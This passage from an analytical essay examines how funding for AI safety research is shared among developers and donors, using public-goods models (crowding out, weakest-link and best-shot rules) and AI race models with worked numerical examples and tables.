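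A comparison with the developers' own safety spending would be more useful, but outsiders have had only rough substitutes. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, by the columnist Parmy Olson (2026), used staff numbers and concluded that investment in safety roles looked negligible beside the money going into more powerful models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted the companies' publications instead. Neither method shows how much the labs spend, because a safety researcher running large experiments can cost far more than a colleague writing theory, and labs don't publish everything they do.

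Developers give much more when they can give in kind. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and respond to biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* lists £100 million from OpenAI in credits and model access, and up to £100 million from Anthropic in credits, access and technical support. Together that is more than 35 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. But if a developer has spare capacity, credits may cost it much less than their face value, and they also introduce scientists to its products. The government and the companies announced their contributions together, so again nobody can see who committed first.

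### Why growth does not prove crowding in

A fund's accounts show what donors gave, but not what they would have given without the early contributions. Suppose a fund has £15 million and a developer then adds £5 million. The table shows four possible histories, in millions of pounds.

| Without the early £15 million, the developer would have spent | Growth in the fund when it joins | Change in its safety spending because of the early money |
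|---|---|---|
| Nothing on this research | 5 | +5 |
| 5 on direct grants to universities | 5 | 0 |
| 5 more on its own safety team | 5 | 0 |
| 20 on independent research | 5 | −15 |

The fund grows by a third in every case. If the developer would otherwise have spent £20 million, and others have already provided £15 million, it pays only the remaining £5 million, as in the standard model. A report that the developer had joined a growing coalition would be accurate, even though the early money had cut its contribution by three quarters.

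Some members of the Alignment Project may well have funded similar work anyway. Before the launch, Schmidt Sciences had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another founding partner, was already running Safeguarded AI, with a budget almost four times the Alignment Project's original £15 million. These donors' contributions to the coalition may have been new money or money moved from their existing programmes.

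OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, described the gift as complementing the company's internal alignment work. If outside research makes in-house research more productive, OpenAI has less reason to cut its own research when it funds outside work. But her description doesn't rule out a fixed budget for both, in which case the gift would leave less money for in-house research.

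Funding for the whole field was also rising quickly. Transformer estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Counterfactual puts the funder's 2025 technical AI safety grants at $140 million. The categories may not match, but a difference that large suggests money was becoming much easier to find. The Alignment Project's 80 percent growth between July 2025 and February 2026 might therefore have happened without early donors influencing later ones.

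Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and newly wealthy Anthropic shareholders could soon become major donors. If they do, many safety funds will grow at once, and each will be able to claim that its early supporters attracted the new money.

### What evidence would settle it?

Dates would be the most useful evidence. An organiser could record when it first approached each donor, what the donor knew about other contributions at the time, and when the donor decided on an amount. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) scheduled funding decisions for November 2025, three months before the institute announced the grants and OpenAI's contribution. If OpenAI decided in January, after learning that there were good proposals the institute couldn't afford, that would strongly support its account. If OpenAI had agreed to give the previous summer and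 waited for a suitable occasion to announce it, the reviewed proposals can't have persuaded it, but the public announcements would look the same.

Researchers would also need the developers' safety budgets from before and after each gift, including computing power and grants to other outsiders. The definition of safety would have to stay fixed, since a company could otherwise hide a cut by relabelling product reliability work as safety. Companies might refuse to publish these figures but let an auditor check them in confidence.

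Refusals are at least as important as contributions, because a study that looks only at the donors who said yes will make early contributions seem more persuasive than they are. Google is not on the Alignment Project's list of funders, although a Google DeepMind scientist sits on its advisory board. Google would be free-riding only if it decided to rely on what others were paying for. It may instead have preferred to spend the money on its own researchers, or never received a request.

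The organisers of a new fund could keep these records from the start at little cost. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* describes an industry body whose organisers could do the same. But even complete records would cover only a handful of developers, each with its own reasons for giving.

Rejected projects offer a larger sample, since about 40 of the proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist didn't receive grants. If the reviewers scored them, researchers could compare those that narrowly missed a grant with those that narrowly won one, much as Andreoni, Payne and Smith did with applicants for British lottery grants. If most of the near misses soon found money elsewhere, the fund was probably paying for work that someone else would have supported. The AI Security Institute's *Grants*, which covers a separate programme, already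 asks applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Following up the near misses would be a better test, because applicants have an obvious reason to say that their work depends on the grant. It would show whether the fund displaced other grantmakers, but not why OpenAI or Microsoft joined.

The missing second round might also show how other donors respond to Britain's funding. Once they learned that the round wouldn't open, donors who had been cutting back because Britain was paying should have given more to outside alignment research, and donors who had been following Britain's example should have given less. But Coefficient Giving announced its grant to Resolution that same summer, which could also have changed donors' plans. And if the institute dropped the round because its partners wouldn't pay again, it would be wrong to treat their lower giving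 as a response to the institute's decision.

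## What if total spending is not what makes AI safe?

Better records could show how much money an early contribution brings in, but not how much that money improves safety. The examples so far have mostly assumed that safety depends on total spending and that a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. Suppose instead that five developers each have a model that could help someone build a weapon. If four spend heavily on protecting their models from theft and the fifth spends nothing, a thief will take the fifth model, and the total spent on security will have made little difference.

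### When efforts don't add up

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the usual method of adding up everyone's efforts with two other ways efforts can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, only the lowest effort counts, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the highest effort counts, as when many people pursue a single prize and everyone benefits if anybody wins it.

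Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security, using a city's defences as an example. If the strength of the city wall depends on the builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the most energetic builder.

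Suppose A and B each spend money on safeguards for their own models, and safety depends only on the lower of the two amounts, G. As before, A values G at 100 ln G and B values it at 60 ln G. If B spends 30 million dollars, A gains nothing by spending 31 million. A does best to match B's spending up to A's stand-alone amount of 100 million, and B does best to match A's up to 60 million.

Any equal pair of amounts up to 60 million is therefore an equilibrium. If both spend 10 million, A's net benefit is 220 million and B's is 128 million. If both spend 60 million, their net benefits rise to 349 million and 186 million. Both prefer the higher level, but a developer that moves up alone wastes the extra money, so both can stay at 10 million.

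A can get them unstuck by going first. It knows B will match anything up to 60 million, and it wants at least that much safety, so it spends 60 million and B does the same. Varian shows that moving in sequence always leads to the best of the equilibria under this rule. It doesn't matter who leads, because B would also choose 60 million.

The two developers together would do slightly better at 80 million each than at 60 million, but A would gain about 8.8 million from the increase and B would lose about 2.7 million. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes the range between the two parties' preferred levels, here 60 to 100 million, as one where either can gain only at the other's expense. Leading by example gets A and B to 60 million each, and A would have to pay B to go any higher.

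Under the best-shot rule, leading has the opposite effect. Suppose A and B are looking for the same discovery and both will use whichever result is better. If A goes first, it commits nothing and leaves B to spend 60 million, as it does when contributions add up.

In this example, the best-shot case and the sum differ when nobody leads, although Varian treats them as equivalent. When contributions add up, A would top up B's 60 million with 40 million. Under the best-shot rule, A would have to spend the full 100 million to improve on B's result, and the improvement is worth only 51 million to A. B paying for everything is therefore an equilibrium, as is A paying 100 million. The table shows the level of effort that counts under each rule, in millions of dollars.

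| What counts | Nobody leads | A leads | B leads | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two | 100 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Lower of the two | Any level up to 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Higher of the two | 60 or 100 | 60 | 100 | 160 |

The results differ because A's effort changes the value of B's. When the lower effort counts, anything B spends beyond A's level adds nothing, so A's spending gives B a reason to spend. Economists call such efforts complements because they reinforce each other. When the higher effort counts, the efforts are substitutes, meaning that one replaces the other. If A spends 100 million, any smaller amount from B adds nothing.

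Hirshleifer therefore expected weakest-link goods to be less underprovided than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods to be more so. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) with players who moved in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. The results also fit the Wisconsin experiment, in which followers were most willing to pay for everything when only the larger contribution counted.

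### Which rule fits AI safety?

A discovery that everyone can copy is close to a best-shot good, where only the best single contribution counts. Once one team has found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, a second team that finds a worse way adds nothing. Crowding out does less harm in this case, because some of the work that B drops would only have duplicated A's.

Research is uncertain, though, so a second attempt is rarely worthless. If two independent teams each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. The second team adds 21 percentage points, compared with the 30 it would add alone. A fund that pays for many different projects is even closer to the ordinary case, in which contributions add up. Pooling can also make contributions add up in a best-shot problem, because A and B can fund one large attempt together instead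 of two smaller ones.

Getting every developer to use the resulting safeguards is closer to a weakest-link problem. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of OpenAI's safety policy, points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might release dangerous ones. Cristian Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that one careless developer could also ruin the whole industry's reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other" in this way.

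The weakest-link rule is too strict for most AI risks. A careful developer prevents the accidents that its own models would have caused, even if a careless competitor causes others. Hirshleifer's correction mentions intermediate cases in which every effort counts but the lowest ones get more weight. Adopting safeguards is probably one of these cases, and it comes closest to the weakest-link rule when one failure could harm everyone, as with a stolen model that helps terrorists make a virus.

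With more developers, the weakest link also tends to get weaker. Ten developers like B would all be content with 60 million. If another joins whose stand-alone amount is 10 million, the others have no reason to spend more than that. Varian finds that when the parties' costs differ, adding more parties makes a system less reliable if it depends on the weakest link, but more reliable if efforts add up.

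A research fund can help by making safeguards cheaper. If its research halved the cost of any given level of protection, A and B would each still spend 60 million but get twice as much protection. Funding methods that the least interested developer can afford may therefore do more good than funding a brilliant technique that only the richest can use. This also means that a developer can lead in funding research without leading in adopting it.

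Matching also stops being B's best choice if B can win customers by being less careful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, notes that a developer that slows down to restrict dangerous capabilities or secure its models puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society. Suppose B earns an extra half million dollars for every million dollars less than A that it spends on safeguards. B then stops matching at 40 million instead of 60 million, and A, if it leads, has no reason to spend more than that.

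Developers have written policies that allow them to lower their safeguards to match their competitors'. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's approach lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The analysis of OpenAI's policy finds a similar tendency in how that policy treats competition. Lowering safeguards in this way is rational in the weakest-link model, because safeguards above the lowest level achieve nothing. But if a developer's safeguards prevent some harm by themselves, lowering them leads to more harm.

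Mengesha mainly discusses how developers and governments would respond after safeguards fail. There is an incentive to free-ride on preparing for that too, and Mengesha expects developers to resist costly measures unless the rules apply consistently to their competitors. Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for particular scenarios. They could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

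Such a register could show many parties what the others plan to do, as A's first move does for B. A developer that would match its competitors needs that information, and Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay. Mengesha also admits that organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out. The case for the register is based on experience in fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, which had decades to build trust.

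The nuclear industry relied on enforcement as well as good examples. According to Trout, the body it set up after Three Mile Island inspects plants and grades their operators. Operators must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's own insurer, and the inspections affect their premiums. It is backed by a regulator that can revoke licences. Trout considers this arrangement unusually effective, and thinks the Frontier Model Forum is very far from being able to play a similar role.

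Varian's analysis of liability also supports a minimum standard. If courts made A compensate B in full for every failure, B would have no reason to take care. That can be harmless when A's effort can replace B's, but it is disastrous when safety depends on the lower of the two efforts. Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it falls short of a set standard, so each has reason to meet the standard as long as the other does. In the example, the standard would be 80 million, the level A and B couldn't reach without a side payment.

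### Leaders in a weakest-link experiment

With two developers, A can be confident that B will match it. With five, each follower also has to trust the other followers, because one low contribution wastes everyone else's effort. In earlier experiments, pairs usually reached the efficient outcome and groups of three did fairly well, but in larger groups contributions quickly fell to the minimum.

Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, tested whether a leader could prevent this. They had 108 people at the University of Kent play in groups of three or four for ten rounds at a time. In each round, every player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned

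0.6 + 0.2 × (the group's lowest number) − 0.1 × (the player's own number)

Each player earned 1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 0.10. In some of the four-player groups, one person chose first and the others saw that choice. This leader was either a random member or whoever volunteered by choosing before the rest.

Leadership helped a little. Four-player groups without a leader earned 0.69 per player on average, slightly less than if everyone had always chosen 1. Groups with a random leader earned 0.74, and groups with a volunteer earned 0.80. Three-player groups without a leader earned even more, at 0.87. Cartwright and colleagues found no significant difference between volunteers and random leaders, whereas Rivas and Sutter found that volunteers did much better than random leaders in a game where contributions were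 added together.

Followers weren't the main problem, since they chose 5.5 on average when the leader chose 7, compared with 3.0 for players in four-player groups without a leader. Leaders could also rescue groups that had already failed. Of the 37 groups with leaders that hit the minimum of 1 at some point, 12 later reached a point where everyone chose at least 5, always after a leader had chosen 6 or 7. None of the 26 groups without leaders did this.

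However, leaders chose 7 in only about a third of rounds, and they chose 1 in about a quarter. This is understandable, because a leader who chose 1 was sure of 0.70, while a leader who chose 7 needed every follower to choose at least 4 to earn as much. Leaders who chose 7 took most of the risk but earned less on average than their followers. Randomly chosen leaders earned 0.64 and their followers 0.81, while volunteer leaders earned 0.82 and their followers 0.95.

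Under Varian's result, any group whose leader goes first should reach the best equilibrium, so this outcome is disappointing, but it is still far better than the outcome when contributions add up and the keener party leads. A developer that adopts strong safeguards early gives the others a reason to follow, but it may back down after one competitor holds back. A small group of leaders might help, because fewer developers would then have to guess what the rest will do.

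Organisers could also publish what each developer has done. The players in Kent learned only the lowest number after each round, and other experiments have found that groups coordinate more easily when they can see everyone's choices. But all the players in Kent wanted the same outcome. If one developer would never choose a number above 3, a leader who chose 7 would be wasting money however well everyone understood the situation.

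### When the payer gets more than the others

The other doubtful assumption is that everyone benefits equally from each dollar. A developer's research may suit its own models best, or it may keep the results to itself. Suppose the money goes into research that each developer runs on its own models, and only a share s of what A learns is useful to B. If A spends g million, B already has the equivalent of s × g million, so it adds

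60 − s × g

Each dollar from A now displaces only s dollars of B's money. If A spends 100 million and s is a half, B spends 10 million instead of nothing, and total spending rises from 100 million to 110 million. Yet B is worse off than if A had shared everything, because it has the equivalent of 60 million of research instead of 100 million. If neither developer shares anything, total spending is 160 million, the efficient total from the original example, but A benefits from only 100 million of it and B from only 60 million. Someone who judged by total spending alone would still prefer this outcome to full sharing.

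A payer may also get an extra benefit from its own contribution even when it shares the results. Its staff may learn to use a method sooner, or customers may trust it more. Like a warm glow, this benefit depends on the payer's own gift. Suppose it is worth 20 ln b to B when B contributes b million, on top of the 60 ln G it gets from the fund. B then keeps giving until

60/G + 20/b = 1

If A gives nothing, B would give 80 million. If A pledges 100 million, B still gives about 36 million instead of nothing. If A led, its best choice would still be to commit nothing, but B would then pay 80 million instead of 60 million.

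The size of the private benefit is not what weakens the crowding out. For a small increase in A's contribution, B takes back a fraction

v / (v + w)

of each dollar. Here v is how quickly B's marginal benefit from the fund falls as the fund grows, and w is how quickly its marginal private benefit falls as its own contribution grows. If B got a flat 25 cents back on every dollar it gave, w would be zero. B would aim for a total of 80 million instead of 60 million, but it would still cut its contribution by a dollar for every dollar from A. Crowding out weakens when B's early dollars are especially valuable to it, for instance because it needs to give something to have any credibility with regulators.

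Much everyday safety work brings a large private benefit to the company that does it. In Trout's example, a company that stopped its chatbot from making things up would gain a big advantage over its competitors, so they all have good reason to try. Preventing rare catastrophes wins few sales, because customers have never experienced them. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said safety research deserved more priority. When the survey's examples of such research also included everyday problems such as biased decisions, just as many wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout reads this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part, though a small shift in survey answers is weak evidence for that.

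A private benefit brings in money, but it can also steer that money towards work the payer wanted anyway. Suppose two projects cost 10 million each. The first is worth 50 million in total, of which B gets 6 million. The second is worth 20 million in total, of which B gets 12 million because it improves B's products. B will pay for only the second, less valuable project. It would have paid for that project without the fund, so its contribution adds nothing.

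*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives governments and foundations similar advice about alignment research. The same technique often makes a model both safer and more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, has taught models to write better summaries as well as to refuse harmful requests. Public money for work that makes models more useful may only replace what companies would have spent, so Guest and colleagues want public funders to look for work that greatly reduces large risks relative to how useful it makes the models. Their examples include deliberate small-scale demonstrations of dangerous failures and ways to stop AI systems from seeking power. They add that a public funder with a large budget may run out of such projects and have to accept a less favourable ratio.

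Safety research can also help developers build more capable models, which may bring new dangers. Guest and colleagues mention researchers who said that research on how models work internally had inspired a way to handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues doubt that such unintended gains matter much, because so many people are already trying to improve capabilities. Researchers can also deliberately describe capability work as safety work to get funding, especially from large programmes that define safety work vaguely. The two can be hard to tell apart, and as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work.

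One response is to share double-edged findings only with people working on safeguards. That would limit how much the findings help capability research, but it would also make them harder for outsiders to check. Guest and colleagues think it will often be the wrong choice.

### Who chooses the research?

A contributor that gets a private benefit from some projects will want a say in which ones the fund supports. A large early contributor is well placed to get that say, because the organisers need its money first. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grantmaker, argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to supervise large models. It describes the Frontier Model Forum's fund as focused mainly on such tests. It thinks companies neglect other areas, including alignment theory and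 interpretability work on small models, and that researchers outside the companies may be more willing to say when a company is acting irresponsibly.

The grantmaker has an interest in this conclusion, and a narrow focus doesn't prove that the companies imposed it for their own benefit, since tests for dangerous capabilities are also useful to governments. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is a counterexample, because it paid for projects that somebody else had selected, many of them theoretical. But even if nobody interferes, researchers who hope for a second grant, or a job at one of the companies, may avoid topics they expect the main donor to dislike.

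Taking away a donor's influence may cost the fund money. Suppose the 20 ln b term in the last example comes mostly from influence over the agenda, and stricter rules reduce it to 5 ln b. With A's 100 million already in the fund, B's contribution falls from about 36 million to about 11 million. If B influenced only how its own money was spent, the organisers would do better to accept that influence unless it wasted more than about 70 percent of B's money. If B influenced how the whole 136 million was spent, they would do better to refuse once the influence wasted more than about 18 percent. A donor who wants to earmark its own gift is therefore much less of a threat than one who wants a seat on the committee that allocates the whole fund.

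Several safeguards could limit this influence without driving donors away. Guest and colleagues suggest that applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk in particular, and that funders consult outside experts and have critics formally challenge the case for each project. Mengesha proposes an independent technical panel for the register of response plans, with rotating members so that companies have little time to win them over. A similar panel could choose a research fund's grants. Mengesha warns that officials, like companies, can capture such a panel, by using it to extend their own authority.

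These safeguards depend on finding experts who are independent and well informed, and in a small field many people who understand the research have worked for the developers or hope to. The experts may also disagree. Some reviewers of *Safeguarding the safeguards* disputed its examples of research that reduces risk without mainly making models more useful. A panel can stop a donor from picking its favourite projects, but the members' own habits and loyalties will still affect which research they judge most important. Splitting the money between two panels with different members would at least give a project a second chance if one panel dislikes it.

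## Can shared safety research make developers race faster?

Suppose a fund pays for a method that halves the danger of any AI model, and every developer adopts it. A developer that was holding back because of the danger now has less reason to do so. It may release a stronger model, or release the same one sooner, and offset some of the safety gain. The basic model leaves out this effect because it treats the research as worth a fixed amount to A and B whatever they do next.

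Economists call this risk compensation. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) cites a 1975 study by Peltzman, who found that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell suggests that something similar may have happened in AI. Training on human feedback made models more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

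This worry dates back to at least 2022. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), lets users explore a race in which safer systems perform less well. In *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, asks readers to imagine that a breakthrough shows every company how to align many of its systems cheaply, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studied the same trade-off between two states, whose willingness to cut corners could depend on how far apart they were, how much performance they lost by making systems safer, and how hostile they were to each other.

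### When extra speed cancels the gain

Let S be the stock of safety knowledge and v the speed that developers choose. The hazard H rises with v and falls with S, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If a fund adds a little knowledge, the hazard changes, per unit of knowledge, by

H_S + H_v × v′(S)

Here H_S is the direct effect of safety knowledge on the hazard, which is negative. H_v is the hazard that each unit of speed adds, and v′(S) is how much faster developers go for each extra unit of knowledge. If the last term, H_v v′(S), is smaller in size than H_S, the added speed cancels part of the safety gain. If the two are equal in size, it cancels all of the gain. If the last term is larger, the research makes catastrophe more likely.

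Trammell's example shows how easily that can happen. A lab chooses a level of capability C, and the chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The lab's expected payoff is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is how much better the lab thinks life without AI would be than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. Suppose k is 1. With S at 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If outside researchers double S to 4, survival would rise to 78 percent at the old level of capability. But the lab now chooses a capability of 3, and survival falls to 47 percent.

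When S doubles, each unit of capability lowers the lab's chance of survival by half as large a proportion. The lab therefore keeps adding capability until the proportional gain from another unit has also halved. This happens when C + k has doubled from 2 to 4, so capability C triples from 1 to 3.

If k is zero, capability rises in proportion to safety knowledge S, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent no matter how much research anyone does. The lab's expected payoff still doubles whenever S doubles, so it might willingly contribute to a fund that makes nobody safer. A developer's willingness to pay is therefore poor evidence that the research will reduce risk.

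Trammell also gets a constant survival chance, of two thirds, from a different formula, so the result doesn't depend on that particular curve. But it does require the lab to be holding back. If the lab in the example couldn't build anything more capable than 1, doubling S would raise survival to the full 78 percent. A reader of the *Notes* objected that AI developers show little restraint, so they have little to relax. Trammell agreed that this was mostly true in 2024, but thought it had a good chance of changing.

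There are some signs of that change. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. Their support may not lead to an actual slowdown, but if developers do start to hold back, they will have more room to speed up again when the research improves.

Overestimating the research can also lower the chance of survival. If the lab believes that S is 4 when it is really 3, it still chooses a capability of 3, and survival falls to 37 percent. A fund that oversells its results could therefore do harm even if the results are useful. Research that reveals a danger has the opposite effect. The same reader argued that much technical safety work helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which may restrain the most optimistic among them.

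### Three labs racing for a prize

The lab in Trammell's example has no competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs competing for commercial leadership during a "takeoff period", which begins when a model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

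The hazard at any moment is

(a + b × v) × e^(−S)

where a is the danger of having models of the current capability in use, and b is the danger of training stronger ones. A lab that slows down has more time to build safety knowledge before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to a. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share reduces every later hazard by about 64 percent.

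A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, so each lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. But it keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of winning the prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes hazard equivalent to at least 8.3 percent a month. The three labs acting together would accept the same delay if it removed the equivalent of 0.25 percent a month. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference.

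Gan took the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which strict safety rules would cut to 40 percent. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and set the advantage of a head start so that they would choose that share.

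Gan next raised either the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety or the productivity of safety research. The table shows the results in percent. For the two rows on safety shares, the risk at an unchanged pace is a calculation from Gan's formulas.

| Change | Risk if labs kept their pace | Capability research share they choose | Resulting risk | Risk under a common speed rule |
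|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 | 75 | 6 |
| Safety share of 10 | 65 | 59 | 68 | 5 |
| Safety share of 25 | 46 | 75 (the limit) | 54 | 4 |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 63 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51 | 78 | 59 | 4 |
| Twice as productive | 32 | 95 (the limit) | 44 | 4 |

The labs speed up in every case, but not enough to cancel the gain in safety. When safety research becomes more productive, their extra speed offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk, so a fund that achieved such an improvement would still do a lot of good.

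Labs don't always speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it were a quarter less productive than in the baseline, they would race at the maximum pace of 95 percent, with a risk of 89 percent. Raising productivity to the baseline level would reduce the risk to 81 percent at that pace, but because the labs also slow down, it falls to 75 percent. They slow down because waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and more productive research makes the wait worthwhile. In Gan's calibration, nobody would slow down at all if safety research taught them nothing.

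It therefore matters whether a fund speeds up learning or delivers its results all at once. Suppose the fund publishes findings at the start that halve every later hazard. A month's delay would then remove half as much hazard, while the prize for arriving early would stay the same. Under Gan's formulas, all three labs would race at the limit, and the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 57 percent instead of 50.

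These gains are small compared with those in the last column of the table, where one rule sets the same research share for every lab. Under the best such rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk is about 6 percent even with the ordinary 5 percent for safety. In September 2026, five AI developers and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race.

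### Publishing safety findings or capability findings

A safety fund usually publishes its results. In Gan's model, whether openness slows a race depends on what the labs publish.

If every lab immediately published all its discoveries about building stronger models, they would all work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry for the prize. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward, so its share of the extra hazard would match its share of the time saved. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

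Publishing safety findings has neither effect, so each lab still has its own frontier and can still win by arriving first. The findings make every model safer, and the labs give up part of that added safety to move faster, as in the table. A fund whose research produces both kinds of finding, as some alignment research does, would fall somewhere between these cases.

Gan's model is not enough to conclude that labs should publish everything. If a lab publishes late or keeps some discoveries to itself, some of the racing returns. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the findings without sharing their own. It also considers only the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals, not the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with published methods.

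### A safety threshold that keeps moving

In Gan's model, any increase in speed adds some risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead assumed a safety threshold for capability, which rises steadily as safety research and public institutions improve. Two developers each choose a speed between 0 and 1, and the threshold rises at a speed g between those limits. There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Once that developer passes it, a disaster can end both developers' profits.

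A developer's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a rate β. Both developers want to grow without going out of business. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both always go at top speed, with pacing. Under pacing, developers that are level at the threshold move forward with it. If one is ahead, the other goes at top speed, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it catch up.

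In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. Both developers' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if they both race than if they both pace. If λ is below that amount, the extra growth is worth the danger and they can't sustain pacing. If a rival will race regardless, a developer that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so it will race too unless λ is above that amount. When λ is between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

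With α at 2 and β at 1, a hazard of 0.4 gives the following outcomes.

| Speed of safety progress | Pacing needs a hazard of at least | Racing needs a hazard of at most | Outcome when the hazard is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety research favours pacing here because developers give up less by staying safe, and a fund that brought the threshold forward enough could end the race. In most of Gan's cases, faster safety research has the opposite effect.

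Faster safety research may not stop developers from racing if danger starts at zero and rises gradually as their capabilities move above the safety threshold. When the threshold rises faster, racing also becomes less dangerous, because the racers don't get as far ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as the developers' top speed. Both companies would be better off if they both kept pace with the threshold, but a company that expects its rival to race loses by slowing down alone.

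A fund would still do some good during such a race, because the developers are already going at top speed and can't respond by going faster. If danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, speeding up safety progress from 0.5 to 0.9 removes four fifths of the hazard that builds up by any given date.

Developers that are level with each other may pause until safety catches up if they are slightly above the threshold, but they keep racing if they are far above it because the wait would be too long. A single large advance in safety research could also help by moving the threshold close enough to make a pause worthwhile.

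Developers that pace along the threshold turn every safety improvement into speed without increasing the danger, so speeding up after a safety advance is not a problem in itself. These developers also have a commercial reason to fund the research, because they can go only as fast as safety progresses. In the constant-hazard case, racers that have already passed the threshold gain nothing if it moves faster. Developers might therefore contribute more if they first expected one another to pace, though each would still prefer the others to pay.

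That expectation depends on what developers can see of each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that can hide new models until release. The longer the delay before a rival finds out, the larger the lead a developer can build, and the harder it becomes to sustain pacing when the hazard is moderate. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay. A fund that paid for ways to check developers' internal progress might then slow a race that a better alignment method would leave unchanged.

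### Who gives up the computing power?

So far, the source of a contribution of money or computing power hasn't mattered, but a developer that contributes chips must take them from some other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, considers one lab that can take them from its customers or from its own capability research.

If the lab moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, it reaches each level of capability on the same date as before. If it takes the computing power from capability research instead, stronger models arrive later, which leaves more time for safety research but also prolongs the danger from existing models. In the baseline, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the prolonged danger, so a unit of computing power moved into safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research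 than if it comes from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

The greater reduction in hazard comes with a longer wait for customers, both for better models and possibly for more computing power, if the lab can switch its research chips to serving them once the takeoff is over. Gan therefore measures how much hazard each source removes per unit of service customers lose.

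| After the takeoff, the chips used for capability research | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Can all serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Can't serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

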